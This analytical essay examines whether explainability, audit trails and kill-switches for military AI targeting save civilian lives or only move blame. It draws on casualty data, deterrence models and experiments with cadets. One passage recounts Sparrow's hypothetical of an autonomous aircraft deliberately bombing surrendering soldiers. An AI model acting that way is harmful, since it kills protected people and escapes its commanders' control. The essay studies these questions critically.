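Better counting can make an effective safeguard look harmful. Suppose strikes kill 100 civilians a month and the military recognises 15 of those deaths. It then introduces full audit trails, which let assessors match many more reports to strikes. Deaths fall to 80 a month, but the military now recognises 40. The official figures would show civilian deaths more than doubling, even though the reform saved 20 lives a month. Conversely, scrapping a database can make a force look more careful than it was.

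### Britain's one admitted death

Britain, a member of the same Coalition, admits to far fewer deaths. In 2019 the Ministry of Defence told Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a London research charity, that its forces had killed 4,315 enemy fighters and one civilian in Iraq and Syria. Donatella Rovera, Amnesty International's crisis adviser, said the claim "beggars belief", given the bombing of densely populated cities (*UK Ministry of Defence says only one civilian killed in its operations*, Amnesty International, 2019). AOAV concluded that nine British strikes between March 2016 and March 2018 had probably killed at least 29 civilians in total. The ministry replied that it had "no evidence" of this (*No evidence to support charity's claim UK airstrikes on IS may have killed civilians*, Forces News).

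A lack of evidence of civilian harm means little if nobody collects that evidence. *Ministry of Mystery* (Byline Times, 2021) reported that AOAV had asked the ministry, under freedom-of-information law, for the number of civilian casualties linked to British operations. The response showed that the military neither records nor estimates how many civilians it kills or injures. AOAV still makes this criticism, and *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) lists the ministry's failure to record civilian harm among the charity's concerns about British plans for autonomous targeting.

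The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), a summary of an independent review, states that Britain keeps no central register of incidents or allegations. Technical experts check allegations against strike records and dismiss most of them, but nobody systematically records the allegations or the reasons for dismissal. The review recommends a tracking system. Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026) reports that the ministry will not publish the full study.

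The same summary defends British targeting on the grounds that planners estimate collateral damage cautiously, commission worst-case models and involve lawyers. Many interviewees took the absence of credible allegations as proof that the system works. That absence isn't proof when a force doesn't systematically look for civilian deaths, though British precautions may well be good. According to the review, confidence in prevention has reduced the incentive to invest in tracking and investigation, and the careful methods may not be sustainable in a faster and larger war.

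Britain's standard of proof may explain part of the difference between its count and the American one. A higher standard leads to fewer false admissions but misses more real deaths. Wilmot reports in *Benefit of the Doubt* that US officials thought the British were "looking for certainty" where there was none. At a tribunal in November 2023, a ministry witness did not know which standard the military used. According to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'*, the tribunal eventually let the ministry withhold its documents on the one admitted death, but found that the lack of any published procedure could undermine public confidence.

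Britain keeps its strike data for long periods, so it has part of an audit trail. But the record ends at impact, so it can't show who died. The ministry counts one civilian death in the campaign, so by its figures a safeguard could have prevented at most one.

### What each measure can hide

Comparing only the number of unlawful strikes would miss too much civilian harm. Margulies gives the example of a planner who relies on low-resolution video because of poor supply management. If that reliance was reasonable, a resulting civilian death may be avoidable without being a violation. Measures of harm include such deaths.

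Outsiders can roughly calculate three of these measures for the Coalition campaign. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, an older edition of its tally, lists 14,886 Coalition strikes in Iraq and 19,904 in Syria, or 34,790 in all. Dividing the two sets of casualty figures by that total gives the rates below. This calculation counts each incident as one strike, which is not always accurate.

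| Measure | From Coalition figures | From Airwars' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 1,475 | 8,264–13,360 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | about 4 | about 24–38 |
| Share of strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1% | about 4.5% |

Total casualties matter most to people under bombardment, but the total depends on much besides targeting. It falls when a front line moves away from a city or a ceasefire begins, whatever software the attacker uses. It also leaves out slower harm. Karlshoej-Pedersen (2025) notes in *Tracking civilian harm from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas* that the indirect effects of these weapons can cut people off from education and livelihoods for years.

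Harm per strike adjusts for the number of attacks, but a "strike" is not a fixed unit. The Coalition recorded one strike whether a single bomb hit a lone vehicle or several aircraft dropped dozens of weapons on a compound. If another force recorded the same compound attack as twelve strikes, its harm per strike would be a twelfth as high. The US Air Force prefers to count sorties in which an aircraft released at least one weapon, which gives a third figure. A force can also lower its average by adding strikes on empty desert positions, even if its attacks on cities become no safer.

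When harm is measured as the share of strikes that harm civilians, a strike that wounds one person counts the same as one that kills twenty. A force could therefore halve this share by avoiding minor incidents while its worst strikes continued.

The share of wrong targets is the measure closest to what explanations might improve. Calculating it requires the attacker's target files and an honest judgement, after the strike, of who the dead were. The result depends heavily on how the attacker defines an enemy. If a force counts everyone who scores seven out of ten as a fighter, it will record the killing of an innocent man with that score as a correct strike. The measure also leaves out civilians killed beside a correctly identified target.

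The gap between predicted and actual casualties covers some of those deaths. American planners in Iraq and Syria used such predictions to apply the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the Pentagon removed from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reports. Comparing the prediction for each strike with a later investigation would show whether planners underestimate the danger. But a commander who expects 20 deaths and causes 20 has a gap of zero. Planners can also improve the score by inflating their predictions, and investigators can improve it by not looking very hard. In Britain, cautious estimates and almost no tracking would produce a very good score. Averages hide errors here too. If planners predict no deaths in one strike and ten in another, and the reverse happens, the average gap is zero although both predictions were off by ten.

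These weaknesses are a reason to publish several measures together, along with the number of strikes and the definition of a strike. Deaths also tend to cluster in a few attacks, so any comparison needs a large number of strikes.

### Accuracy and the number of strikes

The following example is invented. Let *m* be the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, *a* the average number of civilians killed by a wrong strike, and *b* the average number killed by a correct one. Then

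harm per strike = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

Suppose 5% of strikes hit the wrong target and kill 4 civilians on average, while strikes on the correct target kill 0.5. The average number of civilian deaths per strike is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.675. If a new system with good explanations halves the share of wrong targets to 2.5%, the average falls to 0.025 × 4 + 0.975 × 0.5 = 0.5875. Halving the errors reduces deaths per strike by only 13%, because most of the deaths came from strikes on the correct target.

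If the system also lets the force increase its strikes from 100 a day to 1,000, daily civilian deaths rise from 67.5 to 587.5. Wrong strikes rise from 5 a day to 25, even though each strike is half as likely to be wrong. At the improved accuracy, the force could carry out about 115 strikes a day without killing more civilians than it did originally. Perfect identification would raise that limit only to 135.

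Almost nine times as many civilians are dying each day, but only the total shows this. The system would look like a success to anyone who checked only the rates, because the share of wrong targets has halved and harm per strike is lower. If planners had predicted 0.5 deaths for every strike, the average gap between prediction and result would also have halved, from 0.175 to 0.0875.

The example gives some support to an argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, a Carnegie Endowment essay by the law lecturer Shereshevsky (2026) that builds on work with Yuval Shany. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many of these targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets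 in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Destruction could then grow enormously even if every attack were lawful, so on this view AI changes the scale of lawful attack more than its accuracy.

The arithmetic shows that scale can outweigh accuracy, but not that it has done so in any war. Shereshevsky himself calls the point theoretical and asks for empirical work. The example also assumes that the extra strikes would not have happened without the new system. The result changes if the enemy has 10,000 targets and the force will attack all of them with either system, provided the software neither adds targets nor changes the deaths per strike on correct ones. At the old pace and accuracy, the campaign would last 100 days and kill 6,750 civilians. With the new system, it would last 10 days and kill 5,875. Daily deaths would be much higher, but 875 fewer civilians would die in total.

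The argument therefore depends on whether software increases the number of targets a force attacks or only helps it attack the same targets faster. If a system nominates 50 targets a day, the force still needs the aircraft and bombs to hit them. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without the software, or would still attack as widely as human capacity allowed.

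Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter proportionality rule, under which software-assisted strikes would be presumptively illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. In the invented example, this would lower *b*, which explanations and audit trails mostly don't affect. But at 1,000 strikes a day, strikes on wrong targets would still cause 100 deaths a day, more than the original 67.5, even if the rule were so strict that correct strikes killed no civilians. They also consider permitting such strikes only against high-value targets, which could reduce the number of strikes, though states would first have to agree on what counts as high value.

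## Theory on why the safeguards might save lives or only move blame

The claim that good explanations would halve the share of wrong targets was only an assumption. An explanation doesn't change the recommendation it accompanies, so it prevents a wrong strike only if it leads someone to reject advice they would otherwise have accepted. It can also persuade someone to accept advice they would have rejected.

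### Persuasive and discriminating explanations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. Without explanations, users accept 720 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. A persuasive explanation makes every recommendation look well founded, so users accept 810 right ones and 70 wrong ones. A discriminating explanation helps users tell good advice from bad, so they accept 810 right ones but only 40 wrong ones.

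| | No explanation | Persuasive | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 720 | 810 | 810 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 760 | 840 | 870 |
| Civilian deaths | 600 | 685 | 565 |

The last row again uses assumed averages of 4 civilian deaths per strike on a wrong target and 0.5 per strike on a correct one.

With the persuasive explanation, users make the correct decision 84% of the time instead of 76%, but they also approve ten more wrong targets. Nine in ten recommendations are right, so almost anything that makes users trust them more will raise users' accuracy. A developer who measured only accuracy would call this explanation a success. Even the discriminating explanation saves fewer people than it seems to, because it prevents 80 deaths from wrong strikes but also leads users to approve 90 more correct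 strikes, which kill 45 civilians.

The same display can help one analyst judge whether the AI is right but only persuade another to trust it. In Airwars' fictional strike, an analyst who reads the dialect would notice the mistranslated message, but anyone else would take it as one more reason to trust Christo's score.

### A simulation of both effects

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) built both effects into a simulation for MITRE, an American research organisation. Their main example is a clinician who uses software to look for cancer in medical images. One setting moves the clinician's judgement towards the software's recommendation, whether or not it is right. Another, the "explanatory boost", moves the judgement towards the truth on average, although random variation sometimes moves it away.

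In one run, the clinician accepted the software's confident findings of cancer and judged the other images alone. In the next, she read the software's recommendation and explanation before judging those other images. Her decisions improved overall, but she also made some mistakes she would have avoided alone, because the software was wrong and its explanation convinced her.

The simulation shows that explanations can improve the average decision while causing new errors. In war, some of those errors would kill people whom an unaided analyst would have spared. The simulation can't show which effect is stronger in real life, because Lehner and Yeo chose the settings and were mainly interested in tools already known to improve decisions.

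It also matters whether the person or the software judges first. In another run, the clinician judged every case herself and consulted the software only when unsure, which worked well for both patients and clinicians. Lehner and Yeo calculate that if a person and a machine are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right in 91% of cases. A good explanation helps the person work out which one. But forming a judgement first takes extra time, which an analyst with three minutes per target may not have.

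### Who can use an explanation

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes the optimistic case for explainability. Operators could test a weapon in simulated settings, see which cues it relied on, and decide which tasks to trust it with. During an attack, a supervisor could notice an early error in the weapon's analysis. Engineers might program a weapon to fire only if its explanation met certain criteria. Salmanowitz also expects accountability to improve, because investigators could trace a failure to whoever had delegated the task. These benefits depended on research that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was still assessing at the time.

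In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Wood (2024) accepts that explanations help with testing and repair but doubts that they help much in combat. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. A supervisor may be too rushed to read a full explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software highlights the parts of a dog photograph that support a label. The highlighted areas for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so a user can't tell from them which label is right.

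Wood would rather have people who know a particular system well, as a handler knows a dog. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He worries that explainability will become a "check box" that lets forces field systems with poorly prepared operators. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. He attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork between crew and machine, not to opaque software.

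The Vincennes case is weaker evidence than Wood suggests, because the account he quotes also blames a poor interface, which a good explanation might have improved. The dog analogy also has a problem, because a handler sees the dog's mistakes, whereas a targeting analyst may never learn that a strike killed the wrong person, since few reports of civilian harm lead to an admission. Without that feedback, long experience could make analysts more confident without improving their judgment.

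Even if Wood is right about combat, explanations could save lives by helping engineers find a fault before the next strike. This takes longer, and it requires someone to recognise that the earlier strike was a mistake.

### How liability could make people more careful

Explanations and kill-switches directly affect a decision or an attack. An audit trail can also affect behaviour through the threat of punishment. In the standard deterrence model, the expected penalty for a harmful mistake is the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction. People take more care when doing so reduces their expected penalty by enough to outweigh the added burden.

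Let *q₀* be the chance that a hurried approval kills civilians by mistake, and *q₁* the chance after a careful check. Let *d* be the chance that investigators trace such a mistake to the officer, *S* the sanction, and *c* the cost of checking, which includes lost time and missed targets. The officer checks carefully if

(*q₀* − *q₁*) × *d* × *S* > *c*.

Suppose a check cuts the risk of a fatal mistake from 5% to 2% per approval. The check takes the officer 1 unit of effort, and the sanction for a mistake is as bad for the officer as 100 units. If investigators trace one mistake in ten, checking lowers the expected penalty by 0.03 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.3 units, which is less than the effort it takes, so the officer doesn't check. If a full audit trail raises the chance of detection to 60%, checking lowers the expected penalty by 1.8 units. The officer now checks, and fatal mistakes fall from 5 to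 2 in every 100 approvals.

The best theoretical argument that audit trails save lives is that an officer who knows investigators will review the record may behave differently before the strike.

The argument fails if the officer can't act on the threat of punishment. Suppose the officer has forty seconds per target, too little time for a check to find anything. Then *q₀* and *q₁* are both 5%, and the left-hand side is zero however large the sanction. The audit trail still raises the officer's expected penalty sixfold, from 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 to 3, without reducing civilian deaths.

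Missing information has the same effect, for example when no translator is on duty. So does a lack of authority, for example when a superior overrules every rejection. In a milder case, the officer can reject targets but damages their career by doing so. If that raises the cost of care to 5 units, the reduction of 1.8 no longer justifies it. The model therefore predicts that liability will save more lives when it reaches the commanders who set the pace of approvals, hire the translators and decide how to treat officers who reject targets.

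A similar calculation in Lehner and Yeo's simulation shows how liability can backfire. For each outcome that the software changed, they multiply its probability, the chance that someone discovers the software's role, and the resulting loss or gain. In their illustrative figures, reviewers discover 80% of the cancers that a clinician missed because of the software, but only 1% of those she found because of it. The software raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40. But after losses from the discovered errors, the people deciding whether to use it are left with only 0.15, so they do better without it even though it helps patients.

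A commander could likewise avoid a system that would spare civilians, because nobody notices the people it spares. This danger seems smaller in war, where investigators probably trace far fewer than 80% of mistakes.

Explanations can also weaken deterrence. In one run, Lehner and Yeo halved the penalty for missed cancers, reasoning that a clinician who has read an explanation did not simply defer to the machine. Using the software then became worthwhile for the people who decide whether to use it, although diagnostic accuracy had not changed. Lehner and Yeo call the explanation a "cover story" and doubt that it would satisfy reviewers in a real hospital. In the officer's case, halving the sanction to 50 units cuts the benefit of checking from 1.8 to 0.9, which is less than the burden of checking. The officer therefore stops checking, which cancels the effect of the audit trail.

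### The responsibility gap

Deterrence works only if a court or a commander can fairly hold someone liable. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when machines learn, there may be nobody who can fairly be held liable. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely. The operator of an ordinary machine has this knowledge and control because the manual specifies what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

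Matthias imagines a Mars rover that uses the ground it has crossed to learn which terrain is safe, and then falls into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also does not think a human supervisor always solves the problem, since the machine may have better information than the supervisor or work too fast to follow. He argues that if an expert could control every machine, nobody would need the machines.

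Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. A force can instead freeze its software and test it before deployment, which gives commanders some of the knowledge Matthias thinks they lack.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. He argues that nobody can justly be held responsible for this. The designers built the machine to act in ways they could not predict, the commander did not order the crime, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using such weapons would be unethical. Like Human Rights Watch, he expects armies to behave worse if courts have nobody to prosecute. Requiring a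 person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a time, but Sparrow expects that battles will become too fast for a person to stay involved.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply that those who deploy the weapon remain responsible. An adult who gives a child a gun can't escape blame by pointing out that the child made the decision. The comparison is less convincing for a commander who fields a well-tested weapon that fails in a way nobody expected. Simpson and Müller deal with such failures through a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a system must have. An engineer is responsible if a bridge collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is to blame if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years brings it down.

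Some systems can be judged only from many cases. One patient who hallucinates after taking a malaria drug doesn't prove that the drug is too dangerous, because that depends on the rate among all patients. By the same reasoning, regulators could judge a targeting system only from the records of many strikes. They would also need a limit to compare the results with, and the Senate bills mostly lack one. Simpson and Müller make public authorities responsible for setting and enforcing the standard. That would move liability towards people with the power to withdraw a bad system, so it could also save lives.

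### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow fears that nobody will be responsible for a machine's killings, while the anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

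One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors about four minutes earlier, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. One pilot kept raising the nose when he should have lowered it. But the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had started replacing the part on other aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

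Elish traces part of this to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot is at fault under the rules. A kill-switch could put a weapon's operator in the same position, because the manufacturer can blame any wrongful attack on the person who didn't press it.

Records can also concentrate blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video from inside the car showed the safety driver looking down just before the impact, and the press soon focused on her. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off. The driver may have been watching a television programme, so she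 was not simply a scapegoat. But the first public records showed her mistake much more clearly than the engineers' mistakes.

Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see that it had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked for months before the accidents became widely known, so the press blamed the computer. A targeting analyst with an explanation on the screen and a stop button would find it harder to plead ignorance, even if the analyst had no time to use either. The safeguards can therefore weaken an operator's defence without giving the operator real control.

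Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced. She studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, even though the pilot remains legally responsible for the aircraft. A system can therefore save lives and still lead people to blame the wrong person.

### Predictions that separate the two views

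The two sides disagree mainly about whether the people whom the safeguards make responsible can prevent the harm. Their predictions differ in several places.

| What to observe | If the safeguards save lives | If they only move blame |
|---|---|---|
| Users receive some recommendations that researchers know to be wrong | Explanations lead users to reject more of the wrong ones and few of the right ones | Users accept as many wrong ones as before, or more |
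| A force introduces full audit trails | Wrong strikes fall, especially where staff have time and authority to refuse | Wrong strikes continue at the same rate, while more operators face inquiries |
| New information shows civilians near a target | Operators call off the attack in time | Attacks go ahead, and inquiries fault operators for not stopping them |
| Investigators find a mistake | The force changes its software, staffing or pace, and the mistake becomes rarer | The force disciplines the operator, and the mistake recurs |

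The number of people punished is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the safeguards save lives or only move blame. Both views predict more cases at first, because an audit trail makes mistakes easier to trace. If deterrence works, cases and wrong strikes should later decline together. A low number of cases could mean either that operators have become careful or that nobody is investigating. Researchers also can't conclude anything from an unused kill-switch unless they know how many attacks someone should have stopped.

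Experiments with soldiers could test the deterrence model more directly by varying both the time available and whether participants expect a review. Some participants would have forty seconds per recommendation and others ten minutes, and half of each group would know that reviewers will examine a full log and hold them to account. If lack of time defeats deterrence, the log should reduce wrong approvals in the ten-minute group but not in the forty-second group. If it makes no difference even with ten minutes, either the threat of review is too weak or the participants lack something else, such as the information to recognise a mistake. The experiment should also count correct approvals, because participants could avoid wrong approvals by rejecting everything.

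## Experiments on explanations and strike decisions

In an experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from a machine than when it came from human analysts. This is the opposite of what critics of targeting software often fear, which is that soldiers will approve whatever it recommends. Explanations narrowed the difference, which may be bad for civilians, since soldiers who trust a targeting system more may approve more strikes.

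### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with the replica. According to the project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, military personnel assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence comes from either AI or human analysts. If people defer to machines, they should approve more strikes when the intelligence comes from AI.

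Participants approved fewer strikes, especially when the scenario involved high collateral damage. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as a human's. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

When the second experiment gave participants more detail about the intelligence, the difference between the AI and human versions disappeared. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which drew attention to the paper, described the added detail as three points of source data for each scenario. Such data shows the evidence but not how the software reached its recommendation.

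According to the same reader, participants approved more strikes when they felt vengeful towards the adversary, were male or held conservative views. None of these factors bears on whether the target is the right one, and an explanation of the target would not obviously change their influence.

### Why less aversion could mean more deaths

The main findings are about how willing participants were to approve strikes. To learn whether explanations save lives, researchers would also need to know which targets were wrong and whether explanations led participants to reject more of them.

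Even the effect on the number of approvals is ambiguous, because the gap between human-based and AI-based strikes can close whether approvals of AI-based strikes rise or fall. Suppose soldiers approve 60% of strikes that rest on human intelligence and 50% of identical strikes that rest on AI. With source data, they might approve 60% of both, or they might become more cautious and approve 45% of both. Algorithm aversion disappears in each case, but soldiers approve more AI-nominated strikes in the first and fewer in the second. The researchers describe the effect as a reduction in algorithm aversion, which fits the first case better but is compatible with both.

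If approvals do rise, explanations have to prevent enough wrong strikes to offset the deaths from the added ones. The earlier examples assumed an average of 4 civilian deaths per strike on a wrong target and 0.5 per strike on a correct one. At those rates, explanations must prevent at least one wrong strike for every eight correct ones they add, or total civilian deaths rise. If each correct strike instead kills 10 civilians, ten extra approvals kill 100 people, and explanations would have to prevent 25 wrong strikes, at 4 deaths each, to offset them. Aversion was strongest for strikes with high collateral damage, so removing it could add the most approvals there.

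*Black Box Warfare* also reports that explanations led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This is the best reason to hope that explanations would help people catch mistakes, as the discriminating explanations in the earlier model do. But a person can think carefully about three accurate facts and still miss that the phone has changed hands.

The experiments found no automation bias, but they compared trust in a machine with trust in a human. Officers may trust software less than they trust their colleagues and still trust it too much. Suppose officers approve 95 of every 100 recommendations from human analysts and 90 of every 100 from software. They show algorithm aversion, but if 20 of the software's 100 targets are wrong, they approve at least 10 of the wrong ones. The finding therefore doesn't contradict reports that Israeli officers approved suggestions from Lavender,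 a system that nominates people as targets, in as little as 20 seconds.

### Right and wrong advice at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked participants to identify aircraft in pictures, a task with known answers, so that mistakes could be counted. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a plane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. A teammate then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The experimenters described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. In some trials the teammate could not be reached. In the rest, about half of the advice was wrong by design, regardless of how the teammate was described.

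In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed ten such trials, five easier and five harder. They were 45% of the 529 cadets invited, and each earned a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

The main results come from the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate the problem, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. For trials with wrong advice, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

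The cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they can't prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who can't tell the planes apart has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice trials measure skill only crudely.

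Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate how much participants distrusted the machine, because the study counts aversion whenever the advice was right and the participant did not switch. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the results. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

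Real aversion to a machine's advice can kill civilians when the advice is to hold fire. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Less aversion would have saved the people on board, but it would cause civilian deaths when a targeting system correctly recommends a strike on a headquarters with families living next door. Whether reducing aversion protects civilians depends on what the software tends to recommend, and software built to nominate targets mostly recommends attacks.

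The study tested assurances that the system is reliable, which often accompany explanations, but did not test explanations themselves. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the experimenters described the teammate as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, since cadets responded to evidence of testing and ignored the type of teammate.

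In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the assurance made cadets easier to persuade without helping them tell good advice from bad. Trusting such assurances would be sensible in a force whose test reports are honest, but a vendor's brochure or an inflated confidence score could sway a targeting analyst in the same way.

### Australian cadets with a simulated gun

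In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked participants to decide whether to shoot, whereas the aircraft task ends with a label of friend or enemy. In August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy acted as gunners, controlling a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They could open fire only after a "positive identification of hostile intent".

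Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. A stranger appeared in every clip. In one series, the stranger carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothes. In the other, the stranger was a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels on the objects, like those produced by Athena AI, a commercial recognition system. The researchers made some of the labels incorrect. They counted a decision as correct if it followed humanitarian law and the orders.

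Trainees did about equally well with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. This contradicts both the hope that such tools will prevent mistakes and the fear that soldiers will obey them blindly.

Trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger was carrying a camera instead of a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, the standard way to estimate the odds of a yes-or-no choice, they imply about 93% correct decisions for rifles and 29% for cameras in the sharper version of the clips. That would mean trainees shot about seven in ten of the people with cameras, all of whom they should have spared.

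Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. But their eyes were unreliable with the cameras, so they needed the help of a correct label. The researchers had warned everyone that the labels could be wrong, which may have led participants to disregard all of them. A bare label is also hard to use because it comes with no reason to trust it over one's own judgment.

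The null result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from correct labels. For the rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of a correct label is zero, but the margin of error includes an increase in correct decisions about cameras from 29% to about 38%. In a real campaign, an improvement of that size would save many people. In the series with phones and guns, trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time anyway, so the labels had little room to improve their decisions.

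*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which users feel confident in what they see. A targeting analyst usually can't check by direct observation. Christo's score was based on phone records and travel patterns that nobody could have assembled by eye in three minutes, so an analyst has much less independent judgement to fall back on than a gunner does.

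### Explanations that people can check

The civilian study *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found, years before the military studies, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of written reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further gain.

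Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues got a better result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to find the exit of a maze, and an AI proposed an answer. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposed answer easy to verify, people accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer just as easily without it. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. The officer in the deterrence model makes the same calculation, and an explanation reduces the effort of checking.

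The maze study suggests that a military explanation would have to let the user check whether the recommendation is right. Anyone can see whether a highlighted route through a maze reaches the exit or runs into a wall, but a list of reasons why a man is probably a fighter can't be checked that way. The analyst can confirm that the man made six calls to enemy soldiers, but he might have made them because he is a soldier's brother or a baker who supplies the barracks. An explanation of this kind can be accurate in every detail without making the user any better at spotting the wrong target.

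On average, the civilian evidence is discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. An average over so many tasks can hide explanations that work well in some and badly in others, as the experiments with reviews and mazes suggest.

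According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the best designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This fits Wood's doubts about explanations in combat. It might be better to invest in a display that prompts the analyst to record a judgement before it shows the machine's score.

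A German experiment shows how a tool can support this kind of checking. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 participants half an hour to answer a commander's questions using the same 50 news articles about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. One group had an AI search tool that answered questions with references to the full text, along with automatic summaries and highlighted names, places and dates. The other group had a keyword search.

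The AI group produced better assessments, and its probability estimates for various claims were closer to those of experts. It did not become more confident in its sources.

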